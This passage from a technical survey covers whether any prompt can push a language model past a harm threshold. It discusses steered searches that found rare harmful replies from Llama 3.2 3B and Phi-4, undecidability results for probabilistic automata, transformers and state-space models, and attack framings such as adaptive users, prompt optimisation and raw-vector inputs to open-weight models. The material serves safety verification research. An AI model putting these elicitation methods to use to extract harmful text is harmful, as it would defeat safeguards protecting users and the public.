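This method can find much rarer harm than sampling with the same budget. Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive, and used a list of three chemical names as the harm test. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, sampling found no harmful reply, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 0.052 for the probability of one. The steered search proved that the probability was at least 4 × 10^-7. If a service received this prompt 10 times a second, that would mean at least one harmful reply about every three days on average. For a similar prompt to Microsoft's Phi-4, the lower bound was 2 × 10^-14, or about one harmful reply every 140,000 years at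 the same rate. The true probability could be much higher in both cases, so neither bound shows that a model is acceptable.

Cooper and colleagues use beam search to find near-copies of training text. Their search also gives only a lower bound, but it needs no steering because memorised text tends to be among the most probable continuations. In a model trained to refuse, however, harmful replies are improbable, so a search ordered by probability alone may explore only refusals before it reaches its computing limit.

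Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with their own implementation of Nazeri and colleagues' method. They used 50 prompts per task, two models and the same budget for each prompt:

| Task and model | Risky, BEAVER | Risky, steered search | Safe, BEAVER | Safe, steered search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, Qwen3-4B | 19 | 12 | 10 | 0 |
| Code, Gemma-3-12B | 18 | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| Toxicity, Qwen3-4B | 8 | 6 | 22 | 0 |
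| Toxicity, Gemma-3-12B | 47 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The steered search cannot certify a prompt as safe, because it gives no upper bound on the probability of harm. It also found fewer risky prompts, but the comparison used a threshold of 10%, and steering is most useful when harm is far rarer. With a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER could leave harm with a probability of 4 × 10^-7 unresolved.

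## Whether any input takes a probabilistic automaton past a threshold

BEAVER checks one prompt at a time, but there are far too many prompts to check them all, and infinitely many if a conversation can go on without limit. The question of whether any prompt makes harmful text likely is easiest to study on a probabilistic automaton, a small random machine that receives its input from outside, but it is undecidable even for these machines.

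### A machine that reads

Rabin introduced probabilistic automata in 1963. Such an automaton has finitely many states and reads a text one letter at a time. Each letter has its own table of probabilities for moving between states. The automaton accepts the text if it ends in one of a chosen set of accepting states. In a model of a chatbot, a letter can stand for a user's message, and the accepting states can stand for situations in which the chatbot has just given a harmful reply.

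The table for a letter a is a matrix M_a. Each row belongs to one current state and adds up to 1, which makes the matrix stochastic. If π is the list of starting probabilities and f is a column with a 1 for each accepting state and a 0 for every other state, the automaton accepts the input a₁a₂…a_m with probability

π × M_a₁ × M_a₂ × … × M_a_m × f

The emptiness problem is to decide whether any input has an acceptance probability above a given cutpoint λ. It is named for the set of such inputs, which is empty if the answer is no. With λ in place of τ, this is the total-harm form of the any-prompt question, because the acceptance probability is the sum of the probabilities of all random paths that end in an accepting state.

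*Every string has probabilistic automatic complexity at most three* (Kjos-Hanssen, 2026) proves that for any string, some automaton with at most three states accepts it with a higher probability than any other string of the same length. For the string 101, the construction gives the three-state automaton in these tables. It starts in state 3 and accepts in state 1.

| Current state | Letter 0: to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | Letter 1: to 1 | to 2 | to 3 |
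|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

After reading 1, the automaton is in states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. After 10 the probabilities are 0.2, 0.05 and 0.75, and after 101 the probability of state 1 is 0.3125. The eight inputs of length three compare as follows:

| Input | 000 | 100 | 010 | 110 | 001 | 101 | 011 | 111 |
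|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance probability | 0 | 0.1125 | 0.2 | 0.2625 | 0.3 | 0.3125 | 0.3 | 0.2625 |

These probabilities add up to 1.75. The probabilities of all the strings a generating automaton can produce add up to 1, so at most three strings of the same length can each have a probability above 0.25. Here the automaton accepts five of the eight inputs with probability above 0.25, and another automaton could accept every input with probability 1. The counting argument that kept earlier searches small therefore doesn't work here.

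Discarding prefixes with low acceptance probability also fails, because a longer input can have a higher one. This automaton accepts 00 with probability 0 but 001 with probability 0.3.

As with the recurrent networks, a program can try all inputs in order of length, but it will run forever if the automaton accepts none of them with probability above the cutpoint. No algorithm can compute, for every automaton, a length at which the program can safely stop.

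### Who proved it

*Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) traces the history of the undecidability result. Nasu and Honda gave the first proof in 1969. Paz included it in a 1971 monograph and credited them, but later papers almost always attribute the result to Paz. Claus published a second proof, about automata with few states, in 1981. Other researchers later rediscovered and improved its results without knowing of it.

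Condon and Lipton sketched an unrelated third proof in 1989, as a by-product of work on interactive proofs. It builds on a 1981 result by Freivalds, who showed that a probabilistic automaton that can move back and forth over its input can recognise strings of n a's followed by n b's with a small chance of error. A finite automaton without randomness cannot do this, because it cannot count arbitrarily high. Lipton's blog post *the unbounded power of randomness* (2009) describes Freivalds's argument as central to the 1989 proof.

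*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) proves the theorem for three variants of the problem, which ask whether some input has an acceptance probability of exactly 1/2, at least 1/4, or above 1/8.

### Checking a computation with coin flips

Condon and Lipton's proof, in Rote's presentation, starts from a two-counter machine, a program with a finite list of rules and two counters that hold whole numbers. At each step the machine checks which counters are zero, changes each counter by at most 1, and moves to its next rule. Two counters are enough to simulate any Turing machine, so no program can decide whether a given two-counter machine halts when both counters start at zero.

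A run of the machine can be written as a text. For each step, the text has as many a's as the first counter's value, then as many b's as the second counter's value, then the name of the rule state. If the machine starts in state S with both counters at 0, adds 1 to the first counter and moves to state T, then adds 1 to the second and halts in state H, the text is SaTabH.

The automaton that reads such a text can check without randomness that the text has the right format, starts and ends correctly, and moves between rule states as the rules allow. It uses coin flips to check that the counter values follow from each other, because these values can be larger than any number it can store.

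Suppose that two blocks of letters should have the same length. The automaton flips four coins as it reads them:

- It flips a red coin twice for each letter in the first block.
- It flips an orange coin twice for each letter in the second block.
- It flips a blue coin and a green coin once each for every letter in either block.

A coin is lucky if it never shows tails. The automaton reports "different" if red or orange is lucky and neither blue nor green is. It reports "same" if blue or green is lucky and neither red nor orange is. Otherwise it reports nothing, which is nearly always the case. It also tracks the difference between the two lengths modulo 12 and reports "different" whenever the difference is not a multiple of 12.

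| Block lengths | Red flips | Orange flips | Blue and green flips, each | Chance that red or orange is lucky | Chance that blue or green is lucky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 and 16 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 1 in 2.1 billion | 1 in 2.1 billion |
| 10 and 22 | 20 | 44 | 32 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 2.1 billion |

If the blocks have equal lengths, all four coins get the same number of flips, so "same" and "different" are equally likely. If the lengths differ by 12 or more, the coin for the shorter block gets at least 12 fewer flips than blue or green, which makes "different" at least 2,048 times as likely as "same". The automaton only has to track which coins have shown tails and the difference modulo 12, so it needs very little memory. Rote did this with 173 states.

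The automaton makes this comparison for each counter at each step of the run, adjusting when the counter's value should go up or down by 1. It counts one vote for the run if every comparison gives "same" and one vote against if every comparison gives "different". A correct run is equally likely to get either vote, while a run with even one mistake is at least 2,048 times as likely to get a vote against as a vote for.

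Most readings of a run produce no vote, so the input has to repeat the run many times. The automaton accepts at the first vote in favour and rejects after ten votes against. It also rejects if the input ends before either happens.

If the machine halts, an input can repeat the machine's correct run. The automaton then gets ten votes against before one in favour with probability 1/1,024, and with enough repetitions it accepts with probability above 0.99. If the machine never halts, every run in every input contains a mistake, and the automaton accepts with probability at most about 0.005. A program that could solve the emptiness problem with a cutpoint of 1/2 would therefore solve the halting problem.

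This proof uses extremely long inputs. By Rote's rough estimate, a machine that halts after m steps needs about 5 × 4^(m²) repetitions, which is about 8 × 10^60 for a machine that halts after ten. No real conversation is nearly that long, and the proof fails if inputs have a maximum length.

### Small automata and wide gaps

Rote shows that several simple restrictions on the automaton would not let a developer avoid undecidability. The problem is undecidable for every cutpoint strictly between 0 and 1, even if the automaton has only two letters and all its transition probabilities are 0, 1/2 or 1. To prove this, Rote replaces each letter with a binary code and pads the code with 15 extra symbols, so that the automaton can make its 16 coin flips one at a time.

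These automata have simple probabilities but very many states. The problem is also undecidable for automata with few states and very precise probabilities. Rote constructed a single automaton with 11 states and 53 letters for which the problem is undecidable when only the starting probabilities vary. Rote's follow-up, *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (2024), needs only 7 states and 6 letters, with a cutpoint of 1/7. Claus had shown that the problem is decidable for automata with two states.

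The seven-state proof uses the Post correspondence problem, which is to decide, given a list of word pairs, whether some sequence of them spells the same text on both sides. For the pairs (a, ab) and (bc, c), the answer is yes, because using them in order spells "abc" on both sides. The automaton represents the two texts as decimal fractions and tracks their squares and their product. Its acceptance probability exceeds 1/7 only if the fractions are equal. Kjos-Hanssen's automaton similarly reads its input as a binary fraction u and accepts with probability 0.3125 − (u − 0.625)²/1.25, which is highest when u is the fraction for 101.

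The result depends on random starting states, so the fixed automaton is not equivalent to a fixed chatbot. The starting probabilities can have any number of digits, and those digits encode the program whose halting is in question. If the seven-state automaton always started in one known state, there would be only seven questions, and a list of seven answers would settle them.

The acceptance probabilities of such automata exceed the cutpoint by tiny amounts. In the seven-state construction, each additional letter shrinks the margin by a factor of at least 100. A developer would not care about differences that small, and might accept a checker that has to be right only when some input has an acceptance probability above 0.99 or every input has one below 0.01.

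No such checker exists either. The coin-flipping proof already produces a gap of this size, and Rote shows how to replace 0.99 and 0.01 with 1 − ε and ε for any ε above zero. This undecidability is much stronger than that of a consistent model's total harm on a single prompt, where a program fails only if the total is exactly τ.

Few states are enough for the gap version as well. Gimbert and Oualhadj found a way in 2010 to turn a tiny margin into a large one. Their new automaton contains two copies of the original and reads its input in rounds, each made up of several inputs for the original. At the start of each round, it flips a coin to choose between two rules:

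- On heads, it accepts for good if the original accepts every input in the round.
- On tails, it rejects for good if the original rejects every input in the round.

If the new automaton neither accepts nor rejects in a round, it goes on to the next. Suppose the original accepts some input with probability 0.51. In a round that repeats this input 200 times, the new automaton is about 3,000 times as likely to accept as to reject, since (0.51/0.49)^200 is about 3,000. It is extremely unlikely to decide in any one round, but almost certain to decide eventually if there are enough rounds. If the original accepts no input with probability above 1/2, the new automaton is never more likely to accept than to reject, and a biased coin keeps the probability of acceptance below any chosen limit. Rote used this method to obtain the gap version for automata with 15 states.

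### A chatbot that answers a script

A chatbot with a sliding context window fits the definition of a reading automaton if the user writes all the messages in advance. The state is the content of the window, and each possible message is a letter. When a message arrives, the chatbot draws a reply at random and the oldest tokens drop out of the window, which produces the next state. A state is accepting if the latest reply is harmful. The emptiness problem is then whether any script of user messages, however long, makes the final reply harmful with probability above λ.

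This doesn't prove that the question is undecidable for chatbots. The theorem depends on automata that can carry out the coin-flipping check, and whether neural networks can imitate them is a separate question. The theorem also doesn't apply if the conversation has to end when the context window is full.

Researchers in automated planning call the same problem an unobservable Markov decision process. A planner chooses a sequence of actions with random effects and never observes the results. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) showed that no algorithm can decide whether there is a plan, of any length, that succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. An attacker's script corresponds to the plan, and a harmful reply corresponds to success.

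The problem becomes NP-complete when the number of messages is limited, according to *Ergodic Unobservable MDPs* (Chatterjee, Lurie and colleagues, 2024). The input is then the full table of states and probabilities, so anyone can check a proposed script quickly by multiplying matrices.

### Restrictions that make the problem decidable

A cutpoint is isolated if, for some δ > 0, no input has an acceptance probability within δ of it. Rabin proved in his 1963 paper *Probabilistic Automata* that a probabilistic automaton with an isolated cutpoint accepts exactly the same inputs as some automaton without randomness. Emptiness is easy to decide for automata without randomness.

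The gap version does not guarantee that the cutpoint is isolated. If some input has an acceptance probability above 1 − ε, other inputs, such as one that repeats a correct run slightly too few times, can have any probability within the gap. It is also undecidable in general whether a cutpoint is isolated.

Bell and Semukhin (2020) showed in *Decidability of cutpoint isolation for probabilistic finite automata on letter-bounded inputs* that isolation is decidable when inputs are letter-bounded. A letter-bounded input repeats one letter any number of times, then a second letter any number of times, and so on through a fixed list, without returning to an earlier letter. In a conversation, the user might send "continue" any number of times and then "are you sure?" any number of times. The result also covers users who return to earlier messages, provided that they switch between messages at most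 a fixed number of times.

The restriction helps because sending the same message repeatedly means multiplying by the same matrix repeatedly. The powers of a stochastic matrix either converge to a single limit or approach a finite cycle of limits. If the acceptance probabilities can get arbitrarily close to the cutpoint, either they do so as all the repetition counts go to infinity, or at least one count stays below a bound the algorithm can compute. The algorithm tries each possible value for that count and repeats the process for the remaining counts.

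If the cutpoint is isolated, the emptiness problem for letter-bounded inputs is also decidable, but otherwise it remains undecidable in general. Testing for isolation is NP-hard even with three states, and Bell and Semukhin give no upper bound on their algorithm's running time. Real attackers can also vary their messages as often as they like, so their inputs need not be letter-bounded.

Another approach is to restrict the automaton's ambiguity instead, which is the number of paths by which it can accept an input. This number can grow exponentially with the length of the input. Daviaud, Jurdziński and colleagues (2018) proved in *When are Emptiness and Containment Decidable for Probabilistic Automata?* that the gap version is decidable if it grows only polynomially. Their algorithm must distinguish the case where some input has an acceptance probability above 1/2 + ε from the case where every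 input is at 1/2 or below.

The proof cuts off every path after N random choices. Each random choice multiplies a path's probability by at most α, the largest transition probability below 1, so a path with m choices has a probability of at most α^m. With polynomial ambiguity, the number of paths with m choices is at most some polynomial in m. Since α^m shrinks exponentially and the number of paths grows at most polynomially, the discarded paths have a total probability of at most ε when N is large enough. The remaining automaton has a limited number of accepting paths for every input, and the emptiness problem was already known to be decidable for such automata.

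Daviaud and colleagues also proved that without the tolerance ε, the problem is undecidable even if the number of accepting paths grows only linearly.

A program can check in polynomial time whether an automaton meets this condition, but a chatbot with a sliding window would normally fail it. An automaton fails if some input can take it from a state back to the same state along two different paths, ignoring states that can never lead to acceptance. For example, a chatbot might answer a greeting with "Hello" or "Hi". Once later messages and replies have pushed that exchange out of the window, both paths can lead to the same window content, and this can happen repeatedly.

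Losing information about past states breaks this condition, but it is useful elsewhere. Chatterjee and colleagues call an unobservable process ergodic if the effect of its starting state fades whatever the actions are. This means that for every ε there is a number n₀ such that after any sequence of at least n₀ actions, changing the starting state changes the probability of being in any given set of states by at most ε.

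A chatbot with a sliding window is ergodic if it samples from its full next-token distribution, which gives every token a probability above zero. Two copies with different histories may therefore give identical replies by chance until their windows match, and there is a new chance of this each time the window refills.

For such a chatbot, the messages before the last n₀ change the probability of a harmful final reply by at most ε. A program could try every script of up to n₀ messages, and the highest probability it found would be within ε of the highest for scripts of any length. The gap version is therefore decidable. Chatterjee and colleagues prove a similar result for the long-run average, which here would be the share of all replies that are harmful. They also show that comparing that average exactly with a threshold is still undecidable.

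In practice n₀ could be far too large. If the guarantee of forgetting depends on two copies matching token by token through a window of 1,000 tokens, and the least likely token has a probability of 10^-10, the chance of a match in one refill could be as low as 10^-10,000. A chatbot that discards improbable tokens may not forget at all. For instance, it could keep a code word in the window forever by repeating it in every reply.

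### A user who reads the replies

Most attackers read each reply before they write the next message. If the user sees everything in the window, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process, in which the planner always knows the current state, and is much easier to solve. Each state's value is the highest probability of harm that a user can reach from it. This equals the average value of the states that may follow, given the message that makes that average highest. A program can solve these equations for all states together in time polynomial in the number of states.

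An adaptive user can do at least as well as any script, because the user can ignore the replies. The adaptive maximum is therefore an upper bound for scripts, and if it is below τ, no script exceeds τ.

The bound can be very loose. Suppose a chatbot picks one of two code words at random, shows it to the user, and continues only if the next message repeats it. After ten such exchanges, it gives a harmful reply. A user who reads the code words can get the harmful reply with probability 1, but the best script written in advance gets it with probability 1/1,024.

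*Quantitative Model Checking Revisited* describes the same gap in software for checking systems made of several components. Such software usually computes the maximum probability for a decision-maker with full information. That maximum can be higher than any probability the components could reach with the limited information they have, and no program can compute or even approximate the lower figure in general. The higher figure is usually the relevant one for a public chatbot, since an attacker can read its replies.

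There are also cases in between. A reasoning model may keep its chain of reasoning hidden, so that the user sees only part of the state. The complexity for each kind of user, measured by the size of the full table of states, is as follows:

| What the user sees | Limited number of messages | Unlimited number of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a script) | NP-complete | undecidable |
| Part of the state | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |
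| The whole state | polynomial time | polynomial time |

The maximum probability of harm for a user who sees everything is also an upper bound for the other two. A developer could therefore avoid undecidability by proving the stronger claim that even this user cannot push the probability of harm above τ.

The method is impractical because its table needs a value for every possible content of the window, about 10^4,699 values in the earlier example of 1,000 tokens. Its running time is polynomial in the number of states but exponential in the length of the window.

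## Whether any input makes a transformer or state-space model show a behaviour

A table with a value for every text that fits in a chatbot's context window would be far too large to write down. The chatbot's weights determine the same table and fit on a hard drive, so a checker might get further by working from them. Theorists have studied this approach for transformers, the architecture of most current language models, and for state-space models, a recent kind of recurrent network. They usually leave out randomness and study satisfiability, the simpler problem of deciding whether a network that accepts or rejects each text accepts at least one. Some papers call this the emptiness problem, the name used for automata.

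### From an accepted text to a harmful reply

The any-prompt question includes satisfiability, the question of whether a network accepts at least one text, as a special case. Suppose a network computes a score s for each text and accepts the text if s is above 0. A developer can turn it into a language model that replies with a single token, either a harmful one with score s or a harmless one with score 0. Softmax then gives the harmful token a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which is above 1/2 exactly when s is above 0. So some prompt makes the probability of harm exceed τ = 1/2 exactly when the original network accepts at least one text. There is only one harmful reply, so the single-output and total-harm forms of the question have the same answer.

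A program that answered the any-prompt question would therefore also solve satisfiability, so every hardness result for satisfiability applies to the any-prompt question too. Results that make satisfiability easier do not apply as directly, because a real model's replies are long and the total-harm form sums over many of them.

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) describes other checks of the same form. For example, to show that a spam filter rejects every message containing certain keywords, a checker has to rule out any message that contains them and still gets through.

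### What the theorems assume

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and updates these lists layer by layer. In an attention layer, each position scores the other positions and takes a weighted average of their lists. Real transformers use softmax attention, which gives every position some weight. Theorists often use hard attention, which puts all the weight on the position with the highest score. If several positions tie, hard attention either averages them or picks one, such as the most recent. Information about a token's position can come from a positional encoding, which adds numbers that depend on the position, or from masking, which hides later tokens.

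A state-space model has a memory of fixed size. At each token, it multiplies the memory by a matrix and adds a list of numbers that depends on the token. In a gated model, the matrix also depends on the token.

The results below also come from *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025), *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (Alsmann and Lange, 2025), *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025), and *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026). C-RASP, in the third row, is a small programming language for counting tokens. "Growing" precision means the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the text's length.

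| Network | Precision | Length of text | Satisfiability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, hard attention with averaging, detailed positional encoding | exact or growing | unlimited | undecidable | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange |
| Transformer, softmax attention, two attention layers, no positional encoding or masking | exact or growing | unlimited | undecidable | Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues |
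| C-RASP program, or an equivalent two-layer transformer | fixed, but growing inside attention | unlimited | undecidable | Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues |
| Transformer, hard attention to one position, masking only | exact or fixed | unlimited | EXPSPACE-complete | Bergsträßer and colleagues |
| Transformer, softmax or hard attention with averaging, repeating positional encoding | fixed | unlimited | in NEXPTIME | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange |
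| The same, with any positional encoding | fixed | unlimited | decidable, NEXPTIME-hard | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange |
| Transformer as in the first row | exact or growing | limit in unary | NP-complete | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange |
| Transformer as in the first row | exact or growing | limit in binary | NEXPTIME-complete | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange |
| State-space model | exact or growing | unlimited | undecidable | Alsmann and Lange |
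| State-space model | exact | limit in unary | NP-complete | Alsmann and Lange |
| Gated state-space model | exact | limit in binary | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME | Alsmann and Lange |
| Gated state-space model | fixed, at least 6 bits | unlimited | PSPACE-complete | Alsmann and Lange |

Probabilistic automata needed random choices to check counters too large for their memory. These networks make no random choices, but a network with growing precision can store the counters as numbers. Alsmann and Lange use this in their undecidability proof. The input text lists the steps of a two-counter machine, and the state-space model updates the counters by adding or subtracting 1 as it reads. It accepts only if every step follows the machine's rules and the last step reaches the final state.

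The first transformer proof depends on a positional encoding that supplies both the position i and the sum 1 + 2 + … + i. The input text describes a triangle of tiles row by row, and the network uses the sums to find where each row begins and compare every tile with its neighbours. Whether a set of tiles has a valid arrangement of this kind is undecidable, so whether any input makes such a transformer show a given behaviour is undecidable too. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange did not know whether this result extends to softmax transformers. Later proofs show that it does, and they require only that the transformer can count tokens.

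### How counting encodes equations

A Diophantine equation is a polynomial equation whose unknowns must be whole numbers, such as x² = 61y² + 1. In 1900 Hilbert asked for a procedure that decides whether a given Diophantine equation has a solution, and in 1970 Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such procedure exists. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues turn each equation into a C-RASP program that accepts at least one text exactly when the equation has a solution.

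At every position, a C-RASP program can count how often a token has occurred so far. It can add and subtract such counts and compare the result with a constant, but it cannot multiply two counts. The proof gets around this by making the text carry out the multiplication. To encode 2 × 3 = 6, the text uses two x's, three y's and six z's, with capital letters as extra markers (the spaces are only for readability):

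xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY

The program accepts if the text passes these tests:

1. Every x comes before the first y or z.
2. The letters y and Y alternate, starting with y and ending with Y. A z may occur only when there have been equally many y's and Y's, and a Z only when there has been one more y than Y.
3. At every y, the number of z's so far minus the number of Z's so far equals the number of x's.
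4. At every Y, there have been equally many z's and Z's.

Test 4 requires the difference between z's and Z's to return to zero at the end of each block. Test 3 then forces the next block to contain exactly as many z's as x's. With two x's and three blocks, the text must have six z's. Each test compares only sums and differences, but together they make the number of z's equal the number of x's times the number of y's.

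Any Diophantine equation breaks down into small steps of the forms x = c, x + y = z and x × y = z. The text has one segment for each step, with a special token between segments. The program also checks that each variable has the same count in every segment where it appears. A text that passes all the tests encodes a solution to the equation.

The shortest such text can be extremely long. The smallest solution of x² = 61y² + 1 with y above zero has x = 1,766,319,049, so the segment for x² alone needs more than 3 × 10^18 tokens. A tester who tried every shorter prompt would see only rejections. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that no program can calculate, from the size of a C-RASP program, a length at which such a test could safely stop.

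Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues build the multiplication into the network instead of the text. For example, the text "aabbb" with an end marker has six positions. An attention layer that gives all positions equal weight computes the share of b's, 3/6. A single ReLU neuron then keeps this value at each position holding an a and replaces it with 0 everywhere else. A second equal-weight average gives (3/6 + 3/6)/6 = 1/6, which is the share of a's times the share of b's, or (2 × 3)/36. To compare this product with a single count, the network multiplies the count's share by the end marker's share, 1/6, so that both have the denominator 36.

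The undecidability result applies to softmax transformers because equal weights are a special case of softmax attention. The equal-weight networks in the result ignore word order. Two attention layers are enough to make the problem undecidable, but with one layer it is decidable.

### What fixed precision changes

These proofs need counts that grow with the text, so the number of bits needed to store them has no limit. Counting to a million, for example, takes 20 bits. If every number has a fixed number of bits, satisfiability becomes decidable for all the networks in the table, but how hard it is to decide depends on what the network can store.

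For a state-space model, this problem is in PSPACE. If the model has L layers, each with d numbers of b bits, its memory has at most 2^(Ldb) possible contents. On a text with more tokens than that, the same contents must occur twice, and deleting the tokens between the two occurrences leaves a shorter text that still makes the model show the behaviour. A checker can therefore stop at a length that is exponential in the size of the model. It can guess the text one token at a time and store only the current memory and a step counter, which takes polynomial space.

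Alsmann and Lange proved that deciding whether any input makes a gated model show a behaviour is among the hardest problems in PSPACE, even with six-bit numbers. The gate lets the memory track conditions such as "this has been true ever since that happened". For models without gates, they proved only that the problem is NP-hard.

A transformer can attend to any earlier token, so its memory grows with the text. Bergsträßer and colleagues exploit this with a binary counter. Consider a text like this one, in which the letters a, b and c must follow each other in permitted pairs:

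0000a#0001b#0010c#0011b# … #1111b#

At each #, hard attention selects the most recent earlier # and compares the four bits before it with the four current bits. The network accepts only if the first number is 0000, each number is 1 more than the previous one, and the last is 1111, so every accepted text has 16 letters. With N bits, an accepted text needs 2^N letters, although the network's size grows only polynomially in N.

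The full proof places many such rows one after another. The network compares a letter with the one directly above it by attending to the most recent position with the same counter value, which is in the same column of the previous row. Each row can then represent the whole memory of a computer with 2^N cells, and the next row its memory one step later. If that computer counts as high as it can before it accepts, the shortest text the network accepts has at least 2^(2^N) tokens, which is about 10^308 for N = 10.

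Bergsträßer and colleagues describe this as a theorem about fixed-precision transformers, and the construction works with small whole numbers. But it depends on hard attention finding the most recent match, however far back. They show that the problem's complexity drops to NEXPTIME when ties go to the earliest match instead.

Softmax attention with rounding is weaker because, when a transformer spreads its attention evenly over a long text, each position's weight is so small that it rounds to zero. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues showed that if rounding also applies inside attention, and masking is the only source of positional information, the shortest accepted text is at most exponentially long. A nondeterministic checker could guess such a text and run the network on it in exponential time. The EXPSPACE-hardness result therefore does not carry over to softmax transformers that round at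 every step.

### How the length limit is written

The table gives two results for length limits because theorists measure running time against the length of the problem's description, which includes the limit. A limit of 1,000 takes 1,000 marks to write in unary but only ten digits in binary, where each extra digit doubles the largest possible limit. With a binary limit, an accepted text may be exponentially longer than the problem's description, so even writing it down can take exponential time.

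Writing the limit on input length in unary is closer to practice. Running a model with a million-token window already means processing up to a million tokens, so checking a proposed prompt takes no more work than using the model. With a unary limit, satisfiability is NP-complete for both transformers and state-space models.

### Why a high threshold does not help

For a fixed prompt, the single-output question is easy when the probability threshold τ is realistic. Pachet and Roy's model chose the variables' values by coin toss, so each solution of the formula had only a tiny probability.

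If the prompt can vary, the user can supply those values. Suppose a model reads a prompt of m bits, treats them as the values of the variables, and checks the formula. If the formula is true, it writes a harmful text with probability 0.99. If not, it does so with probability 0.01. For the formula (v1 or v2) and (not v1 or v2), the four prompts compare as follows:

| Prompt (v1, v2) | 00 | 10 | 01 | 11 |
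|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula true? | no | no | yes | yes |
| Probability of the harmful text | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

For any τ between these two probabilities, the answer to the any-prompt question is yes exactly when the formula has a solution. The question is therefore NP-hard at τ = 1/2. Estimating the probability roughly is no easier, since a checker that only had to distinguish 0.99 from 0.01 would still solve SAT. Discarding improbable prefixes doesn't help, because the user chooses the prompt and the model never has to generate it. There may be only one harmful prompt among the 2^m.

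Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, proved that this hardness also occurs in transformers with softmax attention. Given a list of questions with desired answers, the problem is to decide whether placing some text before every question can bring the model's average loss on the answers to a chosen value or below. The loss is the negative logarithm of an answer's probability, and the added text's length may be at most polynomial in the length of the answers. The problem is NP-complete even for a single question and answer. The proof sets the maximum loss to ln 2, which for one answer means a probability of at least 1/2.

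In their construction, the prompt repeats the token of each true variable and omits the tokens of false ones. For a formula with 1,000 clauses, it contains 3,000 copies of each true variable's token. One attention layer calculates each token's share of the text, which is at least about 1/N for a true variable, where N is the number of variables, and zero for a false one. The answer has one token for each clause, counting the end token. The next layer makes each of these tokens the most probable one only if the variables satisfy its clause, so the whole answer can reach a probability of 1/2 only if the prompt encodes a solution. The all-true and all-false settings need a separate, quick check.

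If the answer is a forbidden text, this is the single-output form of the any-prompt question, in which the harm test recognises only one text. For a fixed prompt, a program could settle it by running the model once per token. When the prompt can vary, the problem is NP-complete, even when the developer knows the forbidden text, the model has a single working attention layer and τ is 1/2. Yu and colleagues proved that deciding whether some prompt produces the desired answer is also NP-complete when the model always chooses the most probable token.

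The theorem gives little protection against attackers. Yu and colleagues point out that it concerns the best possible prompt, while practical methods for optimising prompts usually find only a locally good one. The developer has to exclude every prompt that works, because an attacker can use any of them.

### Trained models and hand-built ones

In all these proofs, theorists choose the network's weights so that it checks tilings, equations or formulas. Chatbots are not trained to do this, so trained models may be much easier to verify.

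Some evidence supports the objection. The EXPSPACE proof needs a network with very large counters, and Bergsträßer and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether transformers can learn such compact programs. They suggest looking for classes of transformers that cannot contain large counters and might be easier to verify. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues report that trained transformers often handle texts somewhat longer than their training examples, such as 150 tokens after training on 50, but always get worse at some length. A network that starts to miscount at 1,000 tokens cannot check a solution that is 10^18 tokens long.

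Theoretical constructions also often use attention that differs from the attention in real models. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) multiplies the attention scores by the logarithm of the text's length, because ordinary softmax attention cannot stay focused on a few positions as the text grows. According to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), there is only one known proof that a softmax transformer with the same size and weights for every input can simulate any Turing machine. That simulation is exponentially slower than the machine, and it needs a number of bits proportional to the machine's running time.

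But transformers can learn some of the operations that the undecidability proof uses, such as comparing one count with a power of another. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues trained small softmax transformers to decide whether the number of b's in a text was at most the k-th power of the number of a's, for k from 1 to 5. Accuracy was 99% on texts of up to 500 letters, the lengths used in training, and 94% to 97% on texts of 501 to 1,000 letters. The proof requires these comparisons to be right every time, though, and a network that is wrong on one text in twenty would accept many false solutions.

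The formula can also go in the system prompt, so the weights need no special structure and stay the same for every formula. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) proves that a trained language model with a system prompt in ordinary language can simulate any computation through repeated decoding. Suppose a system prompt contains a formula and tells the model to write a certain sentence only if the user's message satisfies it. If the model follows this instruction reliably, a checker that could tell whether some user message produces the sentence would solve SAT for every formula the model can handle.

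The any-prompt question may also be easy for a model this flexible, because the answer is obviously yes. If the model will repeat any text on request, a user can paste in a harmful text and ask for a copy. The same work on universal computation concludes that a prompt exists for every computable behaviour, so when a model fails to show a behaviour, the reason may only be that nobody has found the right prompt. The question is difficult for models that refuse most such requests, where a prompt that produces harmful text may or may not exist.

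The answer also depends on what counts as an input. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) shows that common transformer designs are almost always surjective, so every possible output comes from some input. For a language model, this means that some list of input numbers can produce any given sentence. Most such lists don't correspond to any sequence of tokens, so the result does not show that a user could type a prompt for every sentence. But people who download an open-weight model can feed in numbers directly, and a proof about typed prompts does not cover those inputs.

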